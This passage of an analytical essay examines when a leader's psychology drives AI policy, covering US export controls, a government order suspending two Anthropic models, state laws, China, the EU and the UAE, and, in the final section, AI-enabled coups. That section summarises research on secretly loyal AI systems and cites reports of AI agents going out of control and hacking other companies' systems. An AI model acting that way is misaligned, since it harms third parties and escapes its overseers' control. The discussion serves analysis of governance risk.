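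The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences. That power could be weaker than it sounds, because to stop an arms sale Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked a sale this way.

### A phone call, and an order to Anthropic

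On 21 May 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order inviting companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called Trump that morning without other officials' knowledge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated their support (Fortune, 2026). One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

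Frazier and Rozenshtein take the episode as evidence that policy is "also personal". They published a week before Trump changed his mind and, on 2 June, signed a similar order. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as asking for models 30 days before release, compared with 90 days in the earlier draft. Sacks's call therefore delayed the order by 12 days and may have shortened the review. The main policy survived, even though nobody outside the White House had the power to insist on it.

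Ten days later the government went much further than voluntary testing and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It also said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a stake in the dispute, considered that weakness minor.

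The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) infers that the order relied on a 2018 export control law, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

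Within a month, the same administration hesitated over voluntary tests and took two commercial models off the market. Few people could block either step, so policy could swing in both directions. But press reports attribute the June order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and do not establish whether Trump made the decision himself. If Lutnick made it, the episode is weak evidence about the president's psychology.

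Anthropic had already refused to allow its models to be used in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and DW reports that its negotiations with the government over military and intelligence use failed early in 2026. The Defense Department then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A company's refusal to supply the armed forces stops a project only if its competitors refuse too.

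### An accord, a task force and a channel to Beijing

Some of Trump's most visible decisions on AI in late 2026 created few binding commitments. On 29 September he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that these promises can't be enforced in court. Trump made the accord without needing a vote, and a later president could drop it the same way.

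In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the group answers to the president and his chief of staff, has 120 days to write a report, and will recommend ways to respond to AI incidents under existing legal powers. Clayton may therefore influence what Trump hears about AI, but he cannot create a licensing system.

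Diplomacy gave Trump more freedom. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so either leader could easily abandon it.

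The agreement can be explained without Trump's personality, because Biden had reached a similar one. In November 2024, he and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence could disappear if the lead did, so it is more a judgement about the situation than a lasting trait.

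### State laws that a president cannot repeal

Without a federal licensing law, states have passed their own rules. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has restricted the use of AI in hiring and therapy.

Trump has tried to weaken state AI regulation, but he needs help from courts or legislators. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) notes that an earlier executive order set up a Justice Department task force on AI litigation. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A judge will decide whether that law stands.

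Congress could override the states, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Pillsbury describes a newer bipartisan draft that would temporarily suspend some state laws. On this issue, a president's dislike of regulation becomes policy only if many other people share it.

### China, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates

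In China, party commissions set priorities for AI, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns them into national plans such as the "AI Plus" programme of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. The Cyberspace Administration requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These bodies can slow a policy or alter its details, but no insider seems able to overrule Xi if he takes an interest. Outsiders usually cannot tell when he has, and do not know, for example, whether he personally decided to let Chinese companies buy the H200 chip. China may therefore be the large AI power where a leader's traits matter most, though their effect may also be hardest to prove there.

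In the European Union, one person's temperament should matter much less. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's 27 members decide collectively, by majority if they disagree, and the Court of Justice can cancel a fine. But the rules exclude military uses of AI, which remain with national governments, and a French president has far more personal control over those uses.

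The leaders of the United Arab Emirates face weak checks at home but a strong one abroad. The president's brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is national security adviser and also chairs G42, the company developing a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The two men can commit enormous sums, and no elected legislature can refuse. But the campus needs chips that they cannot make and that require American export licences, so American leaders could stop the project if they changed their minds. An unconstrained ruler's plans may therefore depend on the psychology of another country's leader.

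### Conditions under which psychology would dominate

A leader's psychology would have most influence on an AI decision under six conditions:

- few people can block that particular decision;
- the officials who carry it out are loyal to him;
- secrecy or haste keeps others from objecting in time;
- experts disagree, so he can choose the advice he likes;
- he attends to the matter himself;
- he is a constraint challenger.

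In the earlier formula, s × k, a leader's personal attention to AI raises s, the share of decisions he makes himself. Weak vetoes, loyal officials and secrecy raise k, how strongly his traits carry over into policy. Disagreement among experts raises both. Being a challenger matters most where a leader faces checks he might evade.

The ratings below are inferences from the decisions described above and from research on other subjects. Nobody has measured them.

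| Decision | Few veto players | Loyal officials | Secrecy or haste | Experts divided | Leader attends | Checks a challenger might evade | Likely influence of psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip exports, under current law | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few | Strong |
| US chip exports, if the new bills pass | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | New legal limits | Moderate |
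| US emergency order to a developer | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Court rulings | Strong if he decides himself |
| US military and classified use | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | In a crisis | Limits set by Congress | Strong in a crisis |
| US talks with China | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Few | Moderate |
| US licensing or liability law | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Varies | Few | Weak |
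| Major AI decision in China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Varies | Few | Strong if Xi decides himself |
| EU action against a developer | No | Partly | No | Yes | Rarely | Few | Weak |
| Computing projects in the UAE | At home only | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | American export rules | Strong on spending, weak on chips |

Officials who are loyal to the same president can still disagree and limit one another's choices, at least until he takes a side. Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. In November, Commerce issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Eastland.

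### Would any leader do the same?

Competition may push bold and cautious leaders towards the same policy. Suppose a leader is deciding whether to pause a dangerous line of development. Let q be the extra chance that a rival overtakes his country if it pauses, and F the harm he sees in falling behind. Let d be the chance of a disaster if development continues, and H the harm it would do. He continues if

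qF > dH

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 40 and H is 100. A cautious leader puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and a bold one at 2 per cent, so dH is 10 and 2 respectively. If a pause adds 50 percentage points to the rival's chance of overtaking, qF is 20, which exceeds dH for both leaders, so both continue. If an agreement that both sides can verify cuts the increase to 10 points, qF falls to 4. The bold leader still continues, but the cautious one pauses. Differences between leaders can therefore matter more after successful diplomacy than under intense competition, when both may make the same choice.

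The evidence partly supports this objection. Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether selling chips abroad would help. Rivalry may determine a country's broad aim but still leave its leader a choice of methods, some much riskier than others.

Companies also limit a leader's influence, because they know the most about the technology. Frazier and Rozenshtein question whether the government's own testing centre has the staff for a 90-day review of every important model, and note that companies released six in a recent three-month period. An official who depends on a developer's tests has trouble contradicting the developer's conclusions. But when companies disagree, as they did in May, a president can choose the executives he prefers to believe.

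Company leaders' psychology may matter more than politicians' in decisions about training and releasing AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the voting power in Meta, so its other shareholders cannot outvote him. The research on heads of government does not show how company leaders behave, although the same question of who can block them applies.

Veto players can also stop a leader who wants to slow development. A president who favoured compulsory licences would need the approval of both chambers of Congress, and normally 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Development, as the status quo, continues without any vote. The order to Anthropic shows that a cautious president could halt particular models by letter, at least for a few weeks. A lasting slowdown would need a law, or an agreement that companies and rival governments kept.

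### Could AI free a ruler from the people he depends on?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do the work of the police, soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to obey a ruler. It describes three dangers. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey him. Someone might secretly make systems loyal to himself while others believed they were neutral. Or a small group might have sole access to AI capabilities, such as planning and hacking, that help it seize power.

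The soldiers and police whom Yoon Suk Yeol sent to South Korea's National Assembly in 2024 were half-hearted. Obedient machines might have cleared the building before its members could vote. With such machines, an elected leader's traits could affect national risk-taking as much as a personalist dictator's do, even if the constitution stayed the same. Indices of constraint might not register the difference until the leader used the machines.

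The evidence so far comes from much simpler technology, and it concerns control of protesters rather than officials. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped to suppress later unrest. This supports the claim that AI can weaken vertical constraint, the public's check on a ruler, but it does not show that a ruler can do without generals and ministers.

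Replacing people with AI could also create new dependencies. The ruler would need engineers to maintain the systems, companies to supply them and, in most countries, foreign chips. He also could not be sure that the systems would obey him. Hindustan Times cites reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone out of control and hacked into other companies' systems. Davidson and his colleagues recommend building AI that refuses to help with a coup. Such systems would act as a check on the ruler, provided that he could not have them retrained.

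Even an obedient system might give its owner bad advice. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocrats who rely on AI may get their own biases back as apparently objective analysis, because censorship and fear distort the data it uses. A general who doubts a plan can say so, though he may be too frightened to. If a ruler replaced him with a system trained on reports from frightened officials, nobody would be left to resist the plan, and the ruler might lose his last chance to learn that it was a mistake.
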